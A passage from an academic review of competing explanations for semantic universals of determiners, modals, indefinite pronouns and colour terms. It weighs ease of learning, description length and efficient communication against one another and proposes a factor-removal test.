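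On this account, a non-conservative determiner would be useless or redundant. If "only" were a determiner, "Only students passed" would mean that all students who passed are students, which is always true. "Equi students are at the park" would mean that there are as many students as there are students at the park, which "every" already expresses.

One reason to accept this reply is unrelated to learning. If conservativity comes from sentence structure, complex determiners should be conservative too, and linguists often state the universal for all determiners. The monotonicity and quantity universals don't extend to complex determiners, since "an even number of" is not monotone and "the first three" is not quantitative. Spenader and de Villiers object that their Dutch children easily learned a new determiner that meant "only", which should be impossible on the structural account. But "only"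 can appear in sentences like the ones they used, such as "Flep pirates have a treasure chest", so the children may have understood "flep" as an adverb.

The reply defends the ease-of-learning hypothesis on the grounds that it was never meant to cover conservativity. If that is right, the hypothesis doesn't explain the most widely discussed of the three universals. The networks showed no difference in learning, but that doesn't support the structural account either, because the encoding would have produced the same result whichever account is true.

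### Description length

Perhaps determiners have the meanings they do because those meanings are simple. To measure simplicity, researchers assume a language of thought, a formal language of basic concepts and rules for combining them that models how the mind represents meanings. The description length of a meaning is the length of its shortest formula in that language. For example, if length is the number of operators, "every" has a description length of 1, because it can be written as A ⊆ B. The equivalent formula |A \ B| = 0 has three operators (set difference, size and equality). Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik also use description length as one side of the trade-off in their account of efficient communication.

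Both of them co-wrote the main study of the simplicity explanation. Van de Pol, Lodder and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifiers satisfying semantic universals have shorter minimal description length*, found that monotone, quantitative and conservative quantifiers all have shorter descriptions on average than quantifiers without those properties. They conclude that simplicity partly explains the universals.

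An earlier version, *Quantifiers satisfying semantic universals are simpler* (van de Pol, Lodder and colleagues, 2021), found a small effect. The researchers used eleven operators, including one that picks out an object by its position so that the language could express "the first three". They generated formulas in order of length, up to a length of five, and evaluated each in every situation with at most eight objects. They kept a formula only if no earlier one had the same meaning, which left 24,632 quantifiers. For each property, the regression coefficient was about −0.15, so an increase in length of one standard deviation lowered the odds of having the property by about 14 percent. Lengths also varied little, averaging 4.84 out of a maximum of five, because there are far more long formulas than short ones.

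A different measure of simplicity gives a different result. In *Complexity and learnability in the explanation of semantic universals of quantifiers*, van de Pol, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2019) listed all situations up to a certain size in a fixed order and wrote 1 for each one in which a quantifier is true and 0 for the rest. They then used the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm to count the distinct patterns in the resulting string. A string with few patterns is easy to compress, so the count estimates Kolmogorov complexity.

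They applied this measure to the pairs from the network experiments. The monotone quantifiers were simpler, the conservative ones were not, and the result for quantity was not robust. Symmetry again explains the result for conservativity. The researchers averaged over all orderings of the four regions, and swapping A \ B with B \ A turns "not all" into "not only", so the two averages must be equal. In the much larger collection of 2023, van de Pol and colleagues again found that monotone quantifiers were simpler by this measure, but they found no effect for quantity, and conservative quantifiers were more complex than non-conservative ones. Only the result for monotonicity holds on both measures.

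Katzir, Lan and Peled, in *A note on the representation and learning of quantificational determiners* (2020), build simplicity into the learner itself. Katzir and Lan are also among the researchers who later criticised standard network training for favouring approximate solutions. In their model, the meaning of a determiner is a semantic automaton, a small machine that reads the members of A one by one. It reads 1 for a member that is in B and 0 for one that is not, and it moves between a limited number of states until it accepts or rejects the sequence. The learner looks for the automaton that minimises

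|G| + |D : G|

Here |G| is the number of bits needed to store the automaton, and |D : G| is the number needed to describe the observed scenes using it. A very general meaning takes few bits to store but leaves many for describing the scenes, and the reverse is true of a very specific one.

In one simulation, the learner received 100 scenes that fit "between 3 and 6". It started with "any number of", which took 18 bits to store and 3,954 bits to describe the scenes, or 3,972 in total. After 62 steps it had reached "at least 3", which took 57 + 2,826 = 2,883 bits. After 86 steps it found the correct meaning, which took 106 + 2,757 = 2,863 bits.

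This learner needs only true sentences, whereas the networks also need false ones. This is more realistic, because children rarely hear explicit corrections of word meanings. But the learner does not explain the universals. Katzir and colleagues assume conservativity for convenience, since their automata read only members of A. The automata for "5, 6 or 7" and "2, 5 or 7" are also the same size, although only the first meaning is convex. In a language that has "at least" and "at most" as basic concepts, the convex meaning has a shorter formula. Katzir and colleagues propose using such differences to find out which format the mind uses.

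### Is learning a better explanation than simplicity?

In *Cognitive Thermometers*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik argue that this dependence on the chosen language is the main weakness of description length. Their example is a 2023 study by Fausto Carcassi and Szymanik of 65,536 Boolean categories, which can be defined with operators such as "and", "or" and "not". In a language with nine operators, every category has a formula of at most eight symbols. With only NAND ("not both"), some categories need 16 symbols, and with only "or" and "not", some need 35.

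Longer formulas alone would not matter if the categories stayed in the same order from simplest to most complex. But a 2022 study by the same two researchers found that, while networks generally need more effort to learn logically more complex categories, the strength of the rank correlation between complexity and effort depends on the choice of operators. The order of the categories must therefore change too. In principle, one could infer the right operators from the way people learn, but in the 2023 simulations this worked in well under one percent of cases.

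Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik also compared the two explanations using data from Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld's experiment on a wide range of quantifiers. In a regression, ease of learning predicted the degree of monotonicity much better than description length did. Adding ease of learning to a model with description length explained significantly more of the variation, but the reverse added very little. They reported no coefficients, so the size of the difference is unclear.

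Even a large difference would not show that ease of learning causes the universal. Most of the quantifiers in the data have no word in any language, so the regression measures how learning relates to monotonicity, not which meanings languages adopt. The comparison may also favour learning for technical reasons. Description length takes only a few whole-number values, and if most of them lie close together, as in the 2021 study, it can't predict much. A network's learning curve and the degree of monotonicity also both depend on which situations the researchers use, while the length of a formula does not.

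The claim that learning avoids arbitrary choices is also doubtful. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik argue that the assumptions networks require are more general than those of a language of thought, and cite the agreement between LSTMs and Transformers. But both architectures need an encoding of the input, and conservativity shows how much the results can depend on it. An input with one position for each of the four regions gives the network A ∩ B, A \ B and B \ A as primitives, much as a choice of operators does for a language of thought.

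Simplicity also fails to explain the pair that people find most unequal, "not all" and "not only". The shortest formulas for these meanings, ¬(A ⊆ B) and ¬(B ⊆ A), have two operators each, so description length predicts no difference between them, and the networks showed none.

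## Efficient communication and the objections to it

The efficient-communication hypothesis applies to a whole vocabulary, whereas ease of learning and description length apply to one meaning at a time. Unlike those two explanations, it also covers whether a listener can work out what a speaker meant.

No language can minimise both complexity and communicative cost, but some balance the two better than others. A language lies on the Pareto frontier if no change can reduce one without increasing the other. Languages on or near this frontier should satisfy the semantic universals.

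Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik define the informativeness of a language L as the average success of a speaker and a listener who use it:

I(L) = Σₚ P(p) Σₑ S(e | p) Σₚ′ R(p′ | e) u(p, p′)

- P(p) is the communicative need, the probability that a speaker wants to convey the point p.
- S(e | p) is the probability that the speaker then chooses the expression e.
- R(p′ | e) is the probability that a listener who hears e guesses p′.
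- u(p, p′) is the utility of that guess, which ranges from 0 for a useless guess to 1 for a perfect one.

Communicative cost is 1 − I(L). In the simplest version, the speaker chooses at random among the words that fit, and the listener chooses at random among the points the word covers. The complexity of a language is the sum of the description lengths of its words.

### Modals

Imel, Guo and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *An Efficient Communication Analysis of Modal Typology*, applied this method to modals, words such as "must" and "may" that speakers use to talk about possibilities beyond the here and now. Modals vary in force and flavour. "Must" has strong force because it makes a claim about all the relevant possibilities, and "may" has weak force because it makes a claim about at least one. Flavour is the kind of possibility that counts as relevant. "It must be raining", said when a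 friend comes in with a wet umbrella, has epistemic flavour because it concerns what the evidence allows. "You must upload your homework as a PDF" has deontic flavour because it concerns rules. A third flavour, circumstantial, concerns what the circumstances allow.

English modals have a fixed force, and context usually determines the flavour. In St'át'imcets, a Salish language of British Columbia, the word *k'a* is always epistemic but can mean either "must" or "may". Washo has a modal verb that leaves both force and flavour open. The proposed universal allows all of these. It requires that a modal that can express two combinations of force and flavour can also express the two that result from swapping their flavours. A modal that could mean only "weak epistemic" or "strong deontic" would violate it. Two forces and three flavours make six combinations, which give 63 possible meanings for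 a modal, and only 21 of these satisfy the universal.

To measure complexity, Imel and colleagues count the atoms (basic terms for a single force or flavour) in the shortest logical formula for a meaning. Their examples include a fourth flavour, teleological, which concerns goals:

| Modal | What it can express | Shortest formula | Atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| may | weak epistemic, weak deontic | weak ∧ (epistemic ∨ deontic) | 3 |
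| mought (invented) | weak epistemic, strong deontic | (weak ∧ epistemic) ∨ (strong ∧ deontic) | 4 |
| notcirc (invented) | both forces, every flavour except circumstantial | ¬circumstantial | 1 |

Only "mought" breaks the universal. Every meaning that satisfies it consists of a condition on force and one on flavour, which keeps the formula short.

The listener earns half a point for guessing the right force and half for the right flavour. A language with one modal for all weak meanings and one for all strong meanings has a complexity of 2. The listener always gets the force right and guesses the flavour correctly one time in three, so informativeness is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. A language with one modal for each of the three flavours has a complexity of 3 and an informativeness of 3/4. A language with a separate modal for each of the six combinations has a complexity of 12 and an informativeness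 of 1. None of these three languages is both simpler and more informative than another.

The researchers compared 27 natural languages from 17 families with more than 32,000 artificial ones. They estimated communicative need from modal verbs in English-language news articles. Strong circumstantial meanings were the most common (probability 0.318) and weak deontic ones the least common (0.042). They estimated the frontier with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly made small changes to the best languages found so far.

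They report that every language on the estimated frontier contained only modals that satisfy the universal. Languages with a larger share of such modals also tended to be closer to the frontier (r = 0.54). Natural languages scored 0.94 on average for closeness to the frontier, compared with 0.78 for the whole collection.

Some natural languages were still some distance from the frontier. Mandarin has ten modals in the data, but they express only four meanings, and the extra words add complexity without helping the listener. Imel and colleagues suspect that these apparent synonyms differ in ways that force and flavour do not capture. When they removed synonyms from the data, Mandarin moved substantially closer to the frontier.

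### Quantifiers and indefinite pronouns

The evidence is weaker for quantifiers. Steinert-Threlkeld (2021), in *Quantifiers in Natural Language*, generated artificial languages of up to ten quantifiers and varied how many were of types found in a large survey of natural languages. Languages with a larger share of these types were somewhat closer to the frontier (r = 0.25). But these types are defined in a way that also includes the non-monotone "an even number of", which depends only on the size of A ∩ B, so this result does not directly concern monotonicity. In a separate random sample of languages, closeness to the frontier was almost unrelated to the average degree of monotonicity (r = −0.06) or conservativity (r = 0.07). Few of these languages came anywhere near the frontier, so there may be a relationship there that the sample did not show. The 2026 manuscript nevertheless cites this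 study as evidence that more monotone languages are closer to the frontier. It mentions a statistical analysis but gives no figures.

*Indefinite Pronouns Optimize the Simplicity/Informativeness Trade-Off* (Denić, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2022) used data on real vocabularies to compare indefinite pronouns, such as "someone" and "anyone", in 40 natural languages with those in 479 artificial ones. The natural languages were much closer to the frontier (an average distance of 0.48 against 1.55). Natural languages also differ in how they balance simplicity and informativeness. English has three such pronouns with a total complexity of 4, while Russian has seven with a total of 16 but a lower communicative cost. The researchers then compared artificial languages that satisfy universals proposed by the linguist Martin Haspelmath with ones that do not. Under one of these universals, a pronoun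 that can refer both to a specific person the speaker knows and to no particular person can also refer to a specific person the speaker does not know. Languages that satisfied the universals were closer to the frontier, but the difference was smaller (1.61 against 2.26). Satisfying the universals helps, but does not by itself make a language efficient.

### How much depends on the modelling choices

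All these results require assumptions about what people need to say, how they represent meanings, which artificial languages to use for comparison and how speakers choose their words. The three studies tested different assumptions:

| Assumption | Quantifiers | Indefinite pronouns | Modals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicative need | uniform | English subtitles | English news articles; uniform |
| Complexity | one set of operators | with and without set difference | formula length; number of modals; entropy of the vocabulary |
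| Artificial languages | varying share of natural types; random | matched to natural languages | one large collection |
| Pragmatic reasoning | without | with and without | with and without |

All three studies assume that speakers of every language have the same communicative needs. Denić and colleagues point out that estimating those needs from texts can be circular. If people avoid complicated words, that alone will make the meanings of those words rare in the texts, and the language will seem efficient because its complicated words have rare meanings. Using a uniform distribution avoids this circularity, and all three findings about modals still held under it.

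The results also depend on the choice of utility. Uegaki, Mucha and colleagues (2023), in *Deontic priority in the lexicalization of impossibility modals*, found that if a language has a word for any kind of impossibility, it has one for deontic impossibility (what the rules forbid). Their model accounts for this pattern if deontic meanings get extra utility. Without independent evidence that people value those meanings more, that assumption restates the pattern rather than explaining it. The main findings about modals are less vulnerable to this objection, since they held even when the listener got no credit for a partly correct guess.

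The results depend most on how complexity is measured. Denić and colleagues added set difference to their operators and got the same results. But when Imel and colleagues measured complexity by the number of modals instead of the length of formulas, fewer than 60 percent of the languages on the frontier satisfied the universal completely, and natural languages were no simpler than average. Measuring the entropy of the vocabulary (how unpredictable the choice of word is) had a similar effect.

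These two measures ignore what the words mean, which is a fair defence of formula length against the charge that it favours one kind of meaning over another. But the result comes from using formulas with separate atoms for force and flavour, because meanings that combine the two freely then have short formulas. Imel and colleagues accept that their representation language "encodes an important constraint". The study therefore shows that efficiency can produce the universal if people represent force and flavour separately, which Imel and colleagues assume but do not test.

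One way to rely less on a chosen set of atoms is to measure complexity by ease of learning. *Systematicity between Forms and Meanings across Languages Supports Efficient Communication* (2026) does this for verbs and pronouns by measuring how easily the mapping from meanings to forms can be learned. The new measure was better at distinguishing existing systems from non-existent ones. It also brings the two explanations closer together, because ease of learning becomes one side of the trade-off.

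The choice of artificial languages can make natural ones look better than they are. Denić and colleagues found that the words in their random languages overlapped far more than those in natural languages, which made the random languages needlessly complex. They therefore kept only 479 of the 10,000, which matched natural languages in overlap and in how many meanings the vocabulary covered. Imel and colleagues did not match their languages this way in the modal study. To explore the whole range of possibilities, they also ran their algorithm in reverse to find languages that were both complex and poor for communication. Including these languages lowers the average of the collection, so the gap between 0.94 and 0.78 has little meaning by itself. A more informative comparison would use artificial languages that also satisfy the universal and have as many modals as the natural ones.

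The remaining assumption concerns pragmatic reasoning, in which speakers consider how a listener will interpret each word. Russian has two pronouns for "anyone" in negative sentences and questions, but one of them, *kto-libo*, also has another use. Reasoning about the listener reduces a speaker's probability of choosing *kto-libo* from a half to a third. Adding such reasoning did not change the main results for pronouns or modals, but it can matter elsewhere. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik cite a 2018 study by Marieke Schouwstra of adjectives such as "tall", in which simplicity and accuracy alone favoured mostly non-monotone meanings. Monotone meanings prevailed only when speakers and listeners reasoned about each other.

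### Does efficiency explain convexity?

Many studies of colour terms use a different measure, the information bottleneck, which treats a vocabulary as a way to compress information. Complexity is then the mutual information between meanings and words, and informativeness is the mutual information between words and the things a listener has to identify.

In 2025, Bruneau-Bongard, Chemla and Brochhagen criticised this measure in *Assessing Pressures Shaping Natural Language Lexica*. They showed that its complexity often stays the same when a language gains synonyms. The reason is clear from the formula, where M stands for meanings and W for words:

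I(M; W) = H(W) − H(W | M)

If speakers start to alternate at random between an old word and a new synonym, their choice of word becomes harder to predict. It becomes harder by the same amount for someone who already knows the meaning, so both terms rise equally and the difference between them does not change. The measure therefore doesn't count the extra word that speakers have to remember. Bruneau-Bongard and colleagues also found that a model with further pressures can fit data from natural languages better than one with only complexity and cost.

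Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik point out a related limitation. If each meaning always has the same word, H(W | M) is zero, and complexity depends only on how often speakers use each word. A compact colour category and a scattered one are then equally complex if speakers use them equally often. Any advantage of convex categories must therefore come from how well they help the listener.

Recent studies examine whether there is such an advantage. Koshevoy and Szymanik (2025) measured degree of convexity as in the earlier colour-learning experiment and found that more convex systems are closer to the frontier. Convexity predicted this closeness better than either complexity or informativeness did alone. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) showed that neither convexity nor efficiency implies the other. In their comparison of existing colour systems with hypothetical variants, efficiency distinguished the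 two better than convexity did, and convexity added little.

Koshevoy and Szymanik predict which colour systems are efficient, whereas Imel and Zaslavsky predict which ones exist, so their findings conflict less than they may seem to. Both results make sense if efficiency shapes colour vocabularies and usually produces convex categories as a by-product. But efficiency and convexity are closely correlated, so a statistical comparison cannot show which one is the cause.

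Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *When Efficient Communication Explains Convexity*, looked for the conditions under which efficiency and convexity occur together. They extended the degree of convexity to categories with uncertain boundaries and studied artificial environments as well as colour. The factors that mattered most were how unique the individual meanings are and whether communicative need is itself convex (roughly, whether the meanings people need most form a single region without gaps). Efficiency therefore doesn't produce convexity in every environment. If need has to be convex first, part of the explanation depends on why it is convex.

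### From possible causes to necessary ones

Even if natural languages are close to the frontier, pressure to communicate efficiently may not be the reason. Learners might prefer systems that happen to be efficient. Historical evidence helps a little to narrow the explanations. In 2022, Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues compared the colour terms of Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, at two points 40 years apart. The language had gained new terms but remained nearly optimal, which would be surprising if its vocabulary had changed at random.

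Experiments can separate learning from use more directly. In 2025, Smith and Culbertson studied differential case marking, in which a language marks only some nouns for their role in the sentence. In Spanish, for example, the object of "see" usually takes the marker *a* if it is a particular person but not if it is a house. Such a system is efficient if it uses the marker mostly where a listener would otherwise be likely to misunderstand. According to Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, efficient systems emerged when people used the language to communicate, but not when they only learned it.

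This result is about grammatical markers rather than word meanings, and simulations of colour terms gave a different result. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier found that either iterated learning or communication alone could produce efficient colour systems, though the two together produced the most human-like ones. Communication may therefore contribute more in some domains than in others.

In a 2022 talk, Steinert-Threlkeld presented learning and efficient communication as two answers to the same question and asked how to "resolve" or "dissolve" the tension between them. In their 2026 manuscript, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik concede that the existing studies cannot do this. They list three sufficient explanations for monotonicity: networks learn monotone quantifiers more easily, iterated learning can produce them, and languages near the frontier have more of them. The last is doubtful, given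 the correlation of −0.06 in the 2021 study. None of the three has proved necessary. They therefore call most of their results "how-possibly" explanations, which identify causes that could produce a universal without showing that they did. Such explanations still count against the view that a universal must be an innate feature of language, because they show how more general pressures could lead to it.

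The two researchers propose a test that removes one factor at a time from a model while keeping the others. A factor is sufficient if it can separate existing languages from non-existent ones by itself, and necessary if the model draws this boundary in the wrong place without it. They suggest four factors:

- Representation: some meanings are simpler to represent and easier to learn.
- Organisation: some rules shape a whole system at once. For example, assigning every colour to the nearest typical example makes all the categories convex.
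- Communication: some vocabularies are more useful to speakers and listeners.
- Transmission: passing a language from one generation to the next may amplify the biases of individual learners.

Researchers would have to choose the non-existent languages before running the test, because otherwise they could adjust the comparison until it gave the answer they expected. The list also groups description length and ease of learning under representation, so removing representation as a whole would not show which of the two matters. The test would need a separate version for each.

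Parts of the test could be run with people, who would learn an invented vocabulary, use it with a partner and then teach it to someone new, so that each stage adds another factor. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik still think simulations are necessary, because adults already know a language.

They also predict that convexity has different causes in different domains. Human vision determines which colours lie between two others, so an explanation of colour terms may need an organising rule that uses this structure. But linguists constructed the space of modal meanings, and simple representation and useful communication may be enough to explain its universal. To test the prediction for colour, researchers could distort the colour space in a simulation while keeping representation and communicative need the same. If the model still separated existing colour systems from non-existent ones, the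 explanation would not need the structure of the space.
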